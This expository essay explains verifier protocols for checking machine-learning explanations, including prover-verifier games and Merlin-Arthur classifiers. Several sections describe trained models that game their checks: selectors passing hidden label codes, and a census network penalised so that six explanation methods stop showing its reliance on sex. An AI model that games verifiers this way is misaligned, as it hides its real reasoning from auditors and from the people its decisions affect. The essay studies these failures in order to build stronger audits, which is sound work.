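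Zhang and colleagues' rule still rejects at the first failure, so it doesn't suit the loan claim without modification. But the verifier can use a different multiplier, the chance of the observed result if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. Ramdas and colleagues show that this is the best bet when testing one specific probability against another. A refusal then multiplies the value by 0.98/0.90, about 1.089, and an approval multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. For a bank with 100 approvals, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, and with more approvals it is lower, so the three steps still apply unchanged.

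With no exceptions, the verifier accepts after 36 files, and each exception adds about 19 more. It can also reject once the value falls to 1/20. The same proof, applied to 1 divided by the value, shows that this happens to a true claim at most 5 per cent of the time. A bank with 20 approvals then needs about 60 draws on average, and a bank with 100 approvals needs fewer than 55, compared with the fixed 100. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats the audit of a deployed classifier similarly, as a likelihood-based test of a fairness tolerance that reveals one case at a time and is designed to reach a verdict with few queries.

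### Asking all the questions at once

So far, we have assumed that the prover answers each question before seeing the next. Sending all the challenges together, known as parallel repetition, saves a lot of waiting. It doesn't increase the error in the graph protocol. If the two graphs are isomorphic, k relabelled graphs carry no information about any of the k coins, so the prover guesses them all correctly with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Parallel repetition also reduces the error exponentially for interactive proofs in general.

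Many people took it for granted that the same was true of arguments, whose soundness depends on a limit to the prover's computing power. In 1997 Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, showed that it is not. They built arguments with four messages whose error does not fall at all. With two copies, the idea is roughly this:

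1. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result encrypted. An honest prover has the key and can read it, but a cheat cannot.
2. The prover sends back an encrypted bit of its own, which must not be a copy of the verifier's message.
3. The verifier reveals its coin and the random numbers it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover reveals the same for its own message. The verifier accepts if the two bits match.

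If the encryption prevents anyone from turning one message into a different message with the same content, a cheating prover can only guess, and passes half the time. It passes two consecutive runs a quarter of the time. But when both runs happen at once, it can answer each run with the verifier's encrypted coin flip from the other. The verifier then reveals everything the prover needs to open both messages. Both runs pass whenever the two coin flips agree, which is half the time, so the prover is as likely to pass both runs as to pass a single one.

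The trick needs messages that contain secrets. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, point out that if the verifier sends only public coin tosses, a cheating prover can generate such messages itself and gains nothing from those of other runs. Parallel repetition does work for public-coin arguments and for three-message arguments, and Huang and Kalai prove this even for cheating provers with quantum computers. Bellare and colleagues used four messages and private coins, but had to build a new protocol for each number of copies. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, later found a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies.

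Small changes to a protocol can make parallel repetition reduce its error. In Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, the verifier ends each run early with a small probability and accepts it. This makes a single run slightly less sound, but the error then falls exponentially with the number of parallel runs. Another method encrypts the verifier's messages so that an honest prover can compute its replies without reading them. In *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that k encrypted copies have an error of at most qᵏ plus a negligible term, where q is the error of one copy, which is as good as running them in sequence. If the verifier accepts when enough of the copies pass, the error is bounded by the same binomial sum as in the loan example, again up to a negligible term. For quantum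 interactive proofs, *Parallel repetition with a threshold in quantum interactive proofs* (2020) derives a threshold result from the result for passing every copy.

The loan verifier can send all its file numbers at once if the bank has deposited the model and can no longer alter the files. The answers are then fixed before the numbers are drawn, so the bank cannot coordinate them. If the bank instead composes its replies after seeing the challenges, and the protocol's soundness rests on a cryptographic assumption, the verifier needs either sequential rounds or a theorem showing that sending the challenges together is sound for that protocol.

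### What more rounds cannot fix

More rounds make the verifier surer of the claim as it was formally stated. If the applicant takes "refused because of high debt" to mean that she would have got the loan with lower debts, a thousand passed rounds on the rule about high-debt applicants won't show whether she is right. Zhang and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorems. Checking a formal statement doesn't establish that it captures what the original sentence meant, and a match with a record doesn't establish that the record is correct.

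Repeating rounds doesn't help if the prover can predict the challenges, because q and all its powers then equal 1. Even a properly drawn sample becomes predictable if the verifier reuses it the next year to test a new model, so each review needs a new sample.

Extra draws also cannot make up for a list that leaves people out. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 high-debt applicants applied at a branch and 400 applied online, and the model approved 12 of the first group and 88 of the second. The claim is false, with 100 exceptions. A verifier whose list has only the branch applicants draws from a group with an exception rate of 2 per cent, and accepts after 100 draws with probability 98.5 per cent. Drawing more branch files, with the threshold still at 5 per cent, would make acceptance even more likely.

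An uneven sample is less serious if the verifier knows how uneven it is. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) gives sequential tests for data collected for another purpose, with different sampling probabilities for different groups. The tests can also handle a model or population that changes over time. But reweighting cannot account for people who had no chance of being sampled, because they never appear in the data.

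The error also accumulates over many claims. If a bank submits N false explanations and the verifier accepts each with probability at most δ, the probability that it accepts at least one is at most Nδ. This bound, called the union bound, holds even if the reviews aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 1,000 false explanations at δ = 0.05, the bound is 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1, and the verifier may well accept about 50 of them.

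To keep the chance of even one false acceptance among 1,000 explanations at 5 per cent, the verifier has to set δ to 0.05/1,000 for each explanation. With a detection chance of 0.1 per round, each explanation then needs 94 rounds instead of 29. The verifier can test many rules on the same files, since the bound doesn't require independence, but the bank must state all of them before the draw. If the bank looks at the sample first and then proposes the one rule that fits, N is the number of rules it could have chosen from.

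Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim, but a bank that fails a review may come back with a revised rule. If each false rule has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, a bank that tries 14 will more likely than not get at least one through. The verifier can limit this risk by allowing an error of δ/2 for the first attempt, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, which keeps the total error to at most δ however often the bank returns. If each round has a 0.1 chance of detecting a false rule, each attempt needs six or seven more rounds than the last.

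## Training a classifier to decide from evidence that a prover selects

In the loan example, the bank's model decides and the bank explains afterwards, so the verifier has to test whether the explanation fits the decision. A designer can also reverse the order and have the evidence selected before the decision. One program reads the whole application and picks out a few lines as evidence, and a second program approves or refuses the loan. Because the second program sees only those lines, it must have based its decision on them.

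### A selector and a classifier that cooperate

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a pair for text. They used about 1.5 million beer reviews whose writers had also given star ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. One neural network, the selector, marks some words of a review, and a second predicts the rating from the marked words alone. Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Training adjusts both networks together to lower a single cost:

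(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words).

The first term makes the selected words sufficient for the prediction, the second keeps the selection short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter. For appearance, the selector marked 14 per cent of the text, and 96 per cent of the marked words came from sentences that human annotators had labelled as about appearance. An alternative method that weights every word reached 81 per cent.

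*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the advantage of this design as "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds only for the classifier on its own. The selector processes the whole review, so words it leaves out can still affect the prediction by influencing which words it passes to the classifier.

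### The cheating code

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can fail. A selector could send only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The classifier could then get every label right from the word's position alone. The selection is as short as possible and sufficient for a perfect prediction, but it explains nothing. A selector could also send a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative" or, in the pictures described earlier, sea for boats and sky for islands. The selector still has to work out the class, but as the blog post *Interactive Classification 2* notes, the features it sends need not be related to the features it used.

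Such a code can arise without anyone planning it, because training only lowers the loss, and a code can do that as well as a selection of real evidence can. Yu and colleagues found such codes in Lei and colleagues' model, and pointed out that a better-informed selector makes the problem worse. They built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then selects words to support it. Given a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it sent the classifier ". looks", "no" and "no".

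They add a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left over. Training rewards the selector for leaving few clues to the label in those words, so it can no longer send a comma and leave "swamp water" behind. On the same review, the new selector sent "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Other researchers have tried giving the selector and classifier different learning rates, or making them share the network that reads the text.

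Checking the leftovers does not rule out every code. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with four film reviews, which works along these lines:

| Review | Class | Selector sends | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | positive | good | The film is |
| The film is not bad | positive | The, bad | film is not |
| The film is bad | negative | bad | The film is |
| The film is not good | negative | The, good | film is not |

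The classifier has learned that "The" reverses the meaning of the other word, so it classifies all four correctly. Each leftover occurs once in each class, so the third network can do no better than chance. But every selection is uninformative too. "Good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so does the pair "The, good".

### How a deceiving prover breaks the code

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds a selector that works against the classifier. To find evidence for "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and another on negative reviews, and both try to convince the classifier that their review is positive. Another two selectors and a classifier do the same for "negative". The original aim was to pick out the pros and cons in a review, but the competition also prevents selectors from using a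 code to tell the classifier the label.

Wäldchen and colleagues use three programs. They keep the names Merlin for the helpful prover and Arthur for the verifier, and call the deceiving prover Morgana, after the sorceress in the Arthurian legends.

1. Merlin and Arthur use the code, with sea for boats and sky for islands.
2. Morgana gets a picture of a boat. It contains sky as well as sea, so she sends the sky, and Arthur answers "island". From an island picture she sends the sea.
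3. Arthur cannot tell who sent a patch. If boats and islands are equally common, a patch of sky is now as likely to come from a boat picture as from an island picture. He learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin's code no longer works, so training pushes him towards patches that Arthur can still rely on, such as a hull or a palm tree. Morgana cannot send a hull from an island picture that does not contain one.

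The code fails because the provers can only select what is already in the input. For single words, Chang and colleagues show that the deceiver's best strategy is to send each word as often as the honest selector does, up to the limit set by how often the word occurs in the other class. Suppose 95 per cent of both positive and negative reviews contain a comma, while "delicious" occurs in 20 per cent of positive reviews and 2 per cent of negative ones. The deceiver can send a comma as often as the honest selector does. But if the honest selector sends "delicious" whenever a positive review contains it, the deceiver can send it only a tenth as often. The honest selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

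Morgana also breaks the film code, because she can fool Arthur on all four reviews. Given "The film is not good", for example, she sends only "good", and Arthur answers "positive".

Chang and colleagues' proof assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, that the selectors choose each word independently, and that the deceiver and the classifier play optimally. Real text violates the first assumption, since "not" changes what "good" indicates about a review. Wäldchen and colleagues also object that the result doesn't establish how informative the evidence is when the players play well but not optimally.

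### Why Arthur needs a "don't know" answer

If Arthur had to name a class every time, no amount of training would stop Morgana from fooling him. Most pictures contain some patch that doesn't indicate the class, such as a bit of plain grey. If Arthur answered "boat" to grey, Morgana could fool him with grey from any island picture that has some. If he answered "island", she could do the same with boat pictures.

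Arthur can protect himself from Morgana by answering "don't know", because the soundness error counts only the cases in which she leads him to a wrong class. But he can't always abstain, because completeness counts only correct answers to Merlin's evidence. In Chang and colleagues' design, which has a separate classifier for each class, the equivalent of "don't know" is for every classifier to reject the evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues merge these classifiers into one Arthur, who chooses among all the classes and "don't know", and use one Merlin and one Morgana for all classes. Only Merlin and Arthur run once the system is in use.

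### One prover or two, and how well they must play

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover that always argues for the same answer, say "yes". It therefore helps the verifier when "yes" is right and tries to deceive it when "no" is right. The verifier sees both the input and the prover's message, but is too weak to solve the problem alone. In one task, a small image of red and blue squares contains a plus sign, and the verifier has to name its colour while looking at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus when the plus had the colour it was arguing for. Otherwise, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing lookalike.

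Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false "yes". When they optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99 per cent. A verifier trained with a prover that only ever helped accepted every false "yes". (This figure is labelled precision in the tables but specificity in the captions. Specificity must be right, because a verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.) Anyone who trains an Arthur can run the same test with a fresh, stronger Morgana. High accuracy during training is weaker evidence than passing this test, because the verifier may have learned to recognise some quirk of the prover it trained with.

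Their theory shows that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn to use any information in the messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry none. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the input, the best strategies for both sides are exactly those that form a protocol with no errors. If they choose simultaneously, such a protocol is stable, but so is a useless outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. In practice, Anil and colleagues train the two in alternation, which aims at the simultaneous version, and use the frozen verifier to check the result.

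These results assume that an error-free protocol exists and that training reaches it. With small evidence there is often no such protocol, and during training the players drift between better completeness and better soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give a guarantee that applies to the players' strategies at the time they are measured, even if the players have not reached an equilibrium, so a developer can keep a good snapshot from the middle of training. The guarantee requires Morgana to be roughly as good at finding deceptive evidence as Merlin is at finding helpful evidence, and the data must meet a further condition.

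Using two provers also makes the finished system more useful, because Merlin's task is always to support the correct class. When there are several classes, Anil and colleagues' prover argues for one picked at random, so with ten classes it argues for the correct one only a tenth of the time.

### The training procedure

An input is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a record. Each prover chooses a mask that keeps at most k of them, and a fixed or random value replaces the rest. Arthur, a neural network, converts the masked input into a probability for each class and one for "don't know". The procedure uses two losses:

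- Merlin's loss is −ln(probability of the right class), computed on Merlin's evidence.
- Morgana's loss is −ln(probability of the right class + probability of "don't know"), computed on Morgana's evidence.

Merlin minimises his loss and Morgana maximises hers. The probabilities sum to 1, so Morgana's loss depends only on how much probability Arthur gives to wrong classes. Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) × Merlin's loss + γ × Morgana's loss,

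where γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, Morgana has no influence and the code can return. At γ = 1, Arthur can reach the minimum by answering "don't know" to everything. Wäldchen and colleagues choose values above 0.5, to keep the soundness error low, and find that this also makes training more stable.

Training then runs as follows.

1. Train Arthur as an ordinary classifier on complete inputs.
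2. For each training example, have Merlin and Morgana each choose a mask.
3. Adjust Arthur slightly to lower his combined loss.
4. If the provers are neural networks, hold Arthur fixed, adjust Merlin to lower his loss and adjust Morgana to raise hers.
5. After a pass through the data, train Arthur on the complete inputs again, then return to step 2.
6. Measure completeness and soundness error on data that played no part in training.

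*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) updates the provers before Arthur during training. Its provers select concepts from a list of those recognised in the image, rather than pixels, which makes the method workable on larger images. Parcalabescu, of the company Aleph Alpha, describes how the three roles apply to language models that answer from documents.

Anyone implementing the 2024 paper's procedure should correct two formulas. One is Morgana's loss, which the text describes as above, but a misplaced bracket in the printed formula puts the probability of the right class outside the logarithm: −ln(probability of "don't know") + probability of the right class. Suppose Arthur gives 0.8 to the right class, 0.1 to "don't know" and 0.1 to the wrong class. The loss as described is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, because Morgana has achieved little. The printed formula gives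 −ln 0.1 + 0.8, or about 3.10. If Morgana instead gets Arthur to put 0.9 on the wrong class and 0.1 on "don't know", both formulas give about 2.30. Morgana would therefore score higher under the printed formula for leaving Arthur right than for fooling him.

The other error is a wrong sign in the printed algorithm, which adjusts Morgana to lower her loss. This would make her help Arthur, whereas in the text she maximises the loss. The documentation for the code that Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues released agrees with the text, but its example commands set γ to 2, which the paper's formula does not allow. The code may take γ as the ratio of the two weights, since a ratio of 2 to 1 corresponds to γ = 0.67 in the paper, the value used in the census experiment below.

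### Search or a trained network

Each prover can be a search procedure or a neural network. The search procedure, a Frank-Wolfe optimiser, starts afresh on every input. It lets each pixel's mask value be any number from 0 to 1, improves the values over up to 200 steps, and then keeps the k largest. A network learns from many examples to produce a mask in a single step, so it is much faster once trained.

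Speed matters less for Morgana than finding Arthur's weaknesses. When Arthur can't be fooled, a Morgana network has nothing to learn from and tends to diverge. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the network needs time to recover, whereas a search can exploit it immediately. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also tried a Merlin network with a Morgana search. This puts Merlin at a disadvantage, because he has to apply what he learned in training to new inputs, while Morgana optimises on each new input. They also tried a separate network for each class, which would select evidence for that class from any input, but training became less stable.

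When records have few fields, a computer can try every selection. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 fields out of 14, so Morgana can check them all and always find the best one for its purpose.

Merlin can search for evidence only if he knows the correct class, because his loss depends on it. Labelled test data includes the class, but a new loan application has no label. A bank would have to get one from another classifier or use a Merlin network that has learned to work without it.

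### The census experiment

The bank from the first section wanted to discriminate by sex and hide it. Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a Merlin-Arthur classifier could do this. They took American census records and trained the classifier to "accept" only men, so the right answer was the person's sex. They removed marital status and relationship to the head of the household, which reveal sex too easily, and the statistical weight, which means nothing. Eleven fields remained, including sex. The data had equal numbers of men and women, with 19,564 training records and 9,826 test records.

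Merlin could show Arthur one field per person. To make Merlin hide the real reason, the researchers added a penalty, β, to his loss whenever he showed the sex field. Both provers were search procedures. When the researchers required soundness, they set γ to 0.67 and kept the snapshot with the highest completeness among those with a soundness error of at most 0.1.

| Soundness required? | Penalty β | What Merlin shows | Completeness |
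|---|---|---|---|
| No (γ = 0) | 0 | sex | high |
| No (γ = 0) | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | high |
| Yes (γ = 0.67) | 3.5 | sex | high |
| Yes (γ = 0.67) | 10 | other fields | about 0.45 |
| Yes, with marital status and relationship restored | 10 | mostly relationship | 0.71 |

The second row shows the cheating code again. Every record contains both education and working hours, so Arthur could ignore the contents of the fields and use only which one he received. An inspector reading the evidence would have seen a man judged on education and a woman judged on working hours, with no mention of sex. But Morgana could reverse any answer by sending the other field. Once soundness counted, the code stopped working, and Merlin showed the sex field despite the penalty. He hid it only when the penalty was larger, and completeness then fell to about 0.45.

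Ordinary explanation methods did much worse. For each of six widely used methods, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a standard network on the same task and penalised it whenever the method attributed its decision to sex. Each time, the network still got more than 98 per cent of cases right, but the method now attributed little of the decision to sex. A network without access to the sex field got only 75 per cent right, so the penalised networks must have been using it.

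The 0.45 is close to a coin toss, but Arthur can also answer "don't know", so the figure doesn't justify Wäldchen and colleagues' conclusion that the discrimination stopped. If a field that Merlin sends leads Arthur to a wrong answer, Morgana could have sent the same field. The soundness error is at most 0.1, so Arthur answers wrongly on at most about 10 per cent of Merlin's evidence, provided that Morgana's search finds such fields, which should be easy with eleven to try. He is right in 45 per cent of cases, so he must answer "don't know" in at least another 45 per cent. When he names a sex, he is right at least 45 times in 55, or 82 per cent of the time. The classifier no longer discriminates against everyone, but it may still discriminate against many people, using fields that really differ between men and women.

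The last row of the table shows the same effect more strongly. When the removed fields were restored, Merlin hid the sex field but still conveyed the person's sex, mostly through the relationship field, which has values such as "husband" and "wife". Morgana can't do much about this because the evidence does indicate the person's sex. The system at least lets a person see that decisions depend on the relationship field and judge whether that is acceptable.

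The experiment is also an easy case, because sex determined every right answer, so hiding it was bound to reduce accuracy a lot. In the German credit networks described earlier, swapping sex and marital status changed only 0.27 per cent of decisions. A Merlin that hid a dependence that small would reduce completeness by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to notice.

For commercial use, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness, and that an auditor could test soundness with its own Morgana. This Morgana would have to be at least as powerful as the company's Merlin, or it might miss codes that Merlin can use. As with the loan rule, the auditor would also have to check that the company uses the model it submits.

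## What measured completeness and soundness say about the evidence

Suppose an auditor tests a bank's Merlin-Arthur classifier on past applicants. In each class, Arthur answers correctly from Merlin's evidence 95 per cent of the time, and Morgana leads him to the wrong class 1 per cent of the time. These figures describe Arthur's answers, but an applicant refused after Merlin showed the line "three missed payments" wants to know whether most people with three missed payments belong to the class "refuse". Two theorems by Wäldchen and colleagues connect the figures to that question, under conditions that an auditor can only partly check.

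### Average precision

Average precision extends the precision of a single feature, the share of inputs containing it that belong to the class it is offered for, to everything Merlin selects:

1. Draw an input y at random and let Merlin select a feature from it.
2. Draw a second input x at random from all the inputs that contain this feature.
3. Check whether x and y belong to the same class.

Average precision, Pr(M), is the probability that they do. The second draw does not depend on what Merlin would have selected from x, so a code in which Merlin selects sea to signal boats, for example, has a precision of only 0.5.

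Average precision also limits how uninformative the evidence can be. On average, learning that an input contains Merlin's feature reduces the uncertainty about its class by at least

H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Here H(c) is the uncertainty about the class beforehand, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. In that case, an average precision of 0.94 guarantees a reduction of about 0.67 bits, but only for inputs that contain the feature. Turan and colleagues restate the inequality for the yes-or-no variable of whether an input contains the feature, but that version fails for rare features. If one input in a thousand contains a feature, its presence or absence conveys at most about 0.01 bits about the class.

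An average precision of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that the evidence in any one applicant's case is good. Merlin's selections would still average 0.94 if 12 per cent of them were no better than a coin toss and the rest were perfect.

The auditor can measure precision directly only if the same evidence turns up often enough, and a patch of an X-ray large enough to indicate pneumonia will hardly ever recur pixel for pixel. Turan, in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, notes that researchers had measured precision this way only on simple data, such as handwritten digits and census records. One alternative is to train a second network to fill in the rest of the image realistically, but that network can learn the same bias as the classifier. If the horse photographs in a collection carry a source tag, the network will add the tag to any horse, and a classifier that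 recognises only the tag will seem to recognise horses. Measuring completeness and soundness requires only test inputs with known classes.

### A guarantee for most of the data

The first theorem assumes a perfect Morgana, who finds a deceptive feature whenever an input contains one. Call an input a failure if Merlin's evidence doesn't lead Arthur to the right class, or if Morgana can lead him to a wrong one. For a given Merlin, let ε_M be the share of failures with the best possible Arthur:

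ε_M = min over Arthurs, max over Morganas, of P(input is a failure).

The theorem states that removing a share ε_M of the data is enough to make Merlin's average precision on the rest exactly 1.

The proof removes the pictures that count as failures. Among those that remain, no island picture contains the feature that Merlin selects from a boat picture. Arthur must answer "boat" to that feature, or the boat picture would be a failure. If an island picture also contained the feature, Morgana could send it from there and fool him, so the island picture would be a failure and would have been removed.

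The same argument works for any Arthur, not only the best one. If Morgana can try every selection, as is possible for records with few fields, an auditor can therefore use the measured share of failures. But the theorem describes only the inputs that remain, and removing a few inputs can change the precision of every feature.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a dataset of 14 pictures, built from six different fish and six different fruits.

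| Class | Six pictures | One picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | one fish each | all six fruits |
| B | one fruit each | all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish from class A pictures and a fruit from class B pictures wherever he can, and Arthur answers A to a fish and B to a fruit. This works for the 12 pictures with a single object. Morgana can't fool Arthur on these, because a picture of one fish contains no fruit for her to send, and vice versa. On the two crowded pictures, Merlin's strategy fails and Morgana can fool Arthur. The completeness and soundness errors are therefore both 1/7. With a thousand fish and a thousand fruits, both would be 1/1,001.

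But each fish appears in exactly two pictures, one from each class, so every feature Merlin sends has a precision of 0.5. If we remove the crowded pictures, as the first theorem allows, every feature has a precision of 1.

Whether the evidence is worthless depends on how a person reads it. Reading it as "this picture contains a fish" helps identify the class, since six of the seven pictures with fish belong to class A, but reading it as "this picture contains this particular fish" does not. When the evidence is scattered pixels, a person may be unable to tell which larger group it belongs to.

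Something similar could happen in spam filtering. Suppose each honest message contains a different rare word, and a single spam message contains all of those words. Rare words would then identify honest messages almost without error, even though each one appears in one honest message and one spam message.

### A bound for the whole dataset

The second theorem covers all the data and lets every player be imperfect:

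Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

- ε_c is the completeness error, the share of inputs for which Merlin's evidence fails to lead Arthur to the right class. The theorem uses the class with the larger error.
- ε_s is the soundness error, again for the worse class.
- B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller.
- κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, which measures how far a set of features is spread over many inputs of one class but packed into few of the other.
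- α is Morgana's relative success rate, which compares her skill with Merlin's.

The auditor's figures show where the formula comes from. Suppose there are 100 inputs in each class, and κ and α both equal 1. Merlin succeeds on at least 95 inputs in class A, so at least 95 contain a feature with which he succeeds for that class. At most one input in class B contains such a feature, because Morgana could use it to fool Arthur. An input that contains one of these features therefore belongs to class A with probability at least 95/96.

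That is the precision of the features as a group. Individual features can be less precise, and κ limits by how much, so the theorem counts the one input from class B κ times. It then deducts 0.05 for the inputs on which Merlin failed, because his evidence there could be worthless. If Morgana is weaker than Merlin, dividing by α allows for the deceptive features she missed.

| κ/α | Calculation | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
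|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95/96 − 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 95/105 − 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 95/195 − 0.05 | 0.44 | nothing |

The same test results can thus mean good evidence or guarantee nothing at all, depending on two numbers that the test doesn't measure.

The calculation of κ starts with a set of features, such as all the fish, and uses only pictures that contain at least one of them. Each fish appears in one in six of these pictures in class A and in the only such picture in class B, so the ratio of the two shares is 1 to 1/6, or 6. The ratio can differ between features, so the definition takes the largest ratio among the features in each input and averages these values over the inputs of one class. κ is the largest average that any set of features gives for either class.

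In the fish and fruit example, κ is 6 and the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, while the actual precision is 0.5. The bound approaches 0.5 as the number of fish and fruits grows, so no formula using the same five quantities can give a much tighter bound in general.

Computing κ for real data would require searching every possible set of features, but Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is never larger than K, the greatest number of features that any one input contains. If Merlin sends one field from a record of 11, κ is at most 11. But with a κ of 11, perfect completeness and the soundness error of 0.1 that the census experiment permitted, the theorem guarantees a precision of only 0.48.

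K grows quickly when Merlin can combine fields or pixels. A record with 14 fields contains 3,432 sets of seven, and a 784-pixel image contains 306,936 pairs. The proof bounds κ by the number of sets that Merlin could send. Turan and colleagues, whose provers select sets of concepts, instead bound it by the number of active concepts in an input, but an input with 20 active concepts contains 125,970 sets of 12.

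### Why a weak Morgana makes a system look sound

Suppose 10 per cent of the inputs in each class contain a feature that would lead Arthur to the wrong class, but Morgana finds only a tenth of these features. The auditor then measures a soundness error of 0.01. If Merlin always finds such features when they help him, α is 0.1. With κ equal to 1, the true guarantee is 0.85, but an auditor who assumes that α is 1 will report 0.94.

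For each class, the exact definition of α considers only inputs containing a feature that Merlin uses successfully for that class. It divides Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the other class by Merlin's success rate on such inputs from the class itself. α is the lower of the two results. Morgana therefore needs to find only the features that Merlin can also find, not every weakness.

Giving the two provers the same algorithm doesn't ensure that α is close to 1, because the search can be harder in one class than in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an extreme case. Each image in class A has k bright pixels, whose values add up to a number s. Each of these images has a partner in class B with the same k bright pixels and many others. Merlin sends all k bright pixels from an image in class A, and any k + 1 bright pixels from an image in class B. Arthur answers A if the values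 add up to s, and B if he receives k + 1 pixels.

Arthur gets every image right with Merlin's help, although each feature he accepts for class A also occurs in class B. To fool him, Morgana has to find k pixels that add up to s among the bright pixels of a class B image. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. On large images she will usually fail, so the measured soundness error will be close to zero.

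Wäldchen and colleagues expect real data to pose less of a problem, and suggest strengthening Morgana with a longer search or more starting points. If Morgana tries n different features chosen at random from K, she finds a lone convincing one with probability n/K, so α is at least n/K. (The paper prints this fraction as K/n.) Trying 343 of the 3,432 selections from a record therefore guarantees an α of about 0.1. Turan and colleagues build both provers to the same design and treat this as informal evidence that α is near 1. They say their soundness figures hold only against the kind of Morgana they trained.

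### More test inputs do not reduce the error

Twenty rounds of the graph protocol cut the soundness error from a half to about one in a million, because each round tests the same claim and a cheating prover has to pass them all. Testing a Merlin-Arthur classifier on more inputs does not reduce its soundness error. Each input is a separate case, and the soundness error is the share of cases in which Arthur can be fooled. If that share is 1 per cent, a larger test only estimates it more precisely.

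Running the same input many times doesn't lower the error, because fixed networks return the same evidence and the same answer each time. To lower it, the developer has to change the system, for instance by training it further.

The error rate can be above zero even when a test produces no failures. If the error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failures in 3/ε independent trials is about 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for rounds. An auditor who sees no failures in n such trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

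To establish a soundness error of at most 0.01, an auditor must test 300 inputs from each class and find that Morgana fails on all of them. A larger κ requires a proportionally larger test. If κ is 100, Morgana must fail on all of 30,000 inputs per class to restore a precision of 0.94. If the auditor knows only that κ is at most 3,432, the test needs about a million inputs per class.

When there are failures, Wäldchen and colleagues add a margin of √(ln(4/η)/(2N)) to each measured error rate, where η is the accepted chance that a margin is too small. With N = 10,000 inputs from each class and η = 0.05, the margin is 0.015, which is larger than the auditor's soundness error of 0.01. The binomial distribution gives a much tighter limit for rare errors. If Morgana succeeds on 100 of 10,000 inputs, the true error rate is at most about 0.012 with 95 per cent confidence.

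The auditor also needs test data that played no part in choosing the system. If a developer saves 20 snapshots during training and picks one with no failures on the test set, the limit for that snapshot doubles to about 6/n, by the union bound.

Wäldchen and colleagues' formula also includes a term for the difference between the test data and the population on which the bank will use the system. More test data of the same kind doesn't reduce this term. In PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs, water strongly predicts the label "boat", though water elsewhere often has no boat on it. If Merlin selects water and passes every test, the auditor has learned only that water predicts "boat" in this collection.

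### Tests on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with directly measured precision on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained one set of classifiers to tell 2s from 4s and another to tell 6s from 9s. To measure the precision of a selection, they looked for other images with the same values in the selected pixels. They couldn't measure κ and α, so they assumed both were small constants.

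In ten training runs on 6s and 9s, the measured precision was never below the bound. They were close for large masks, but the bound fell sharply for small ones. One reason is that Arthur tended to answer "don't know" for one of the digits when he saw only a few pixels. If he recognises 95 per cent of the 9s but answers "don't know" to 80 per cent of the 6s, the completeness error is 0.8, and the bound can't exceed 0.2 even if every selection is perfectly precise. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding a term to Arthur's training that keeps completeness equal across the classes.

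The bound was closest when both provers were search procedures or both were networks. It was too pessimistic when a Merlin network played against a Morgana search, since that pairing puts Merlin at a disadvantage.

These results support the assumption about κ and α, but only for two pairs of digits. The direct measurements are also rough. One selection of pixels from a 4 matched 13 images, all of them 4s. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a precision of about 0.8.

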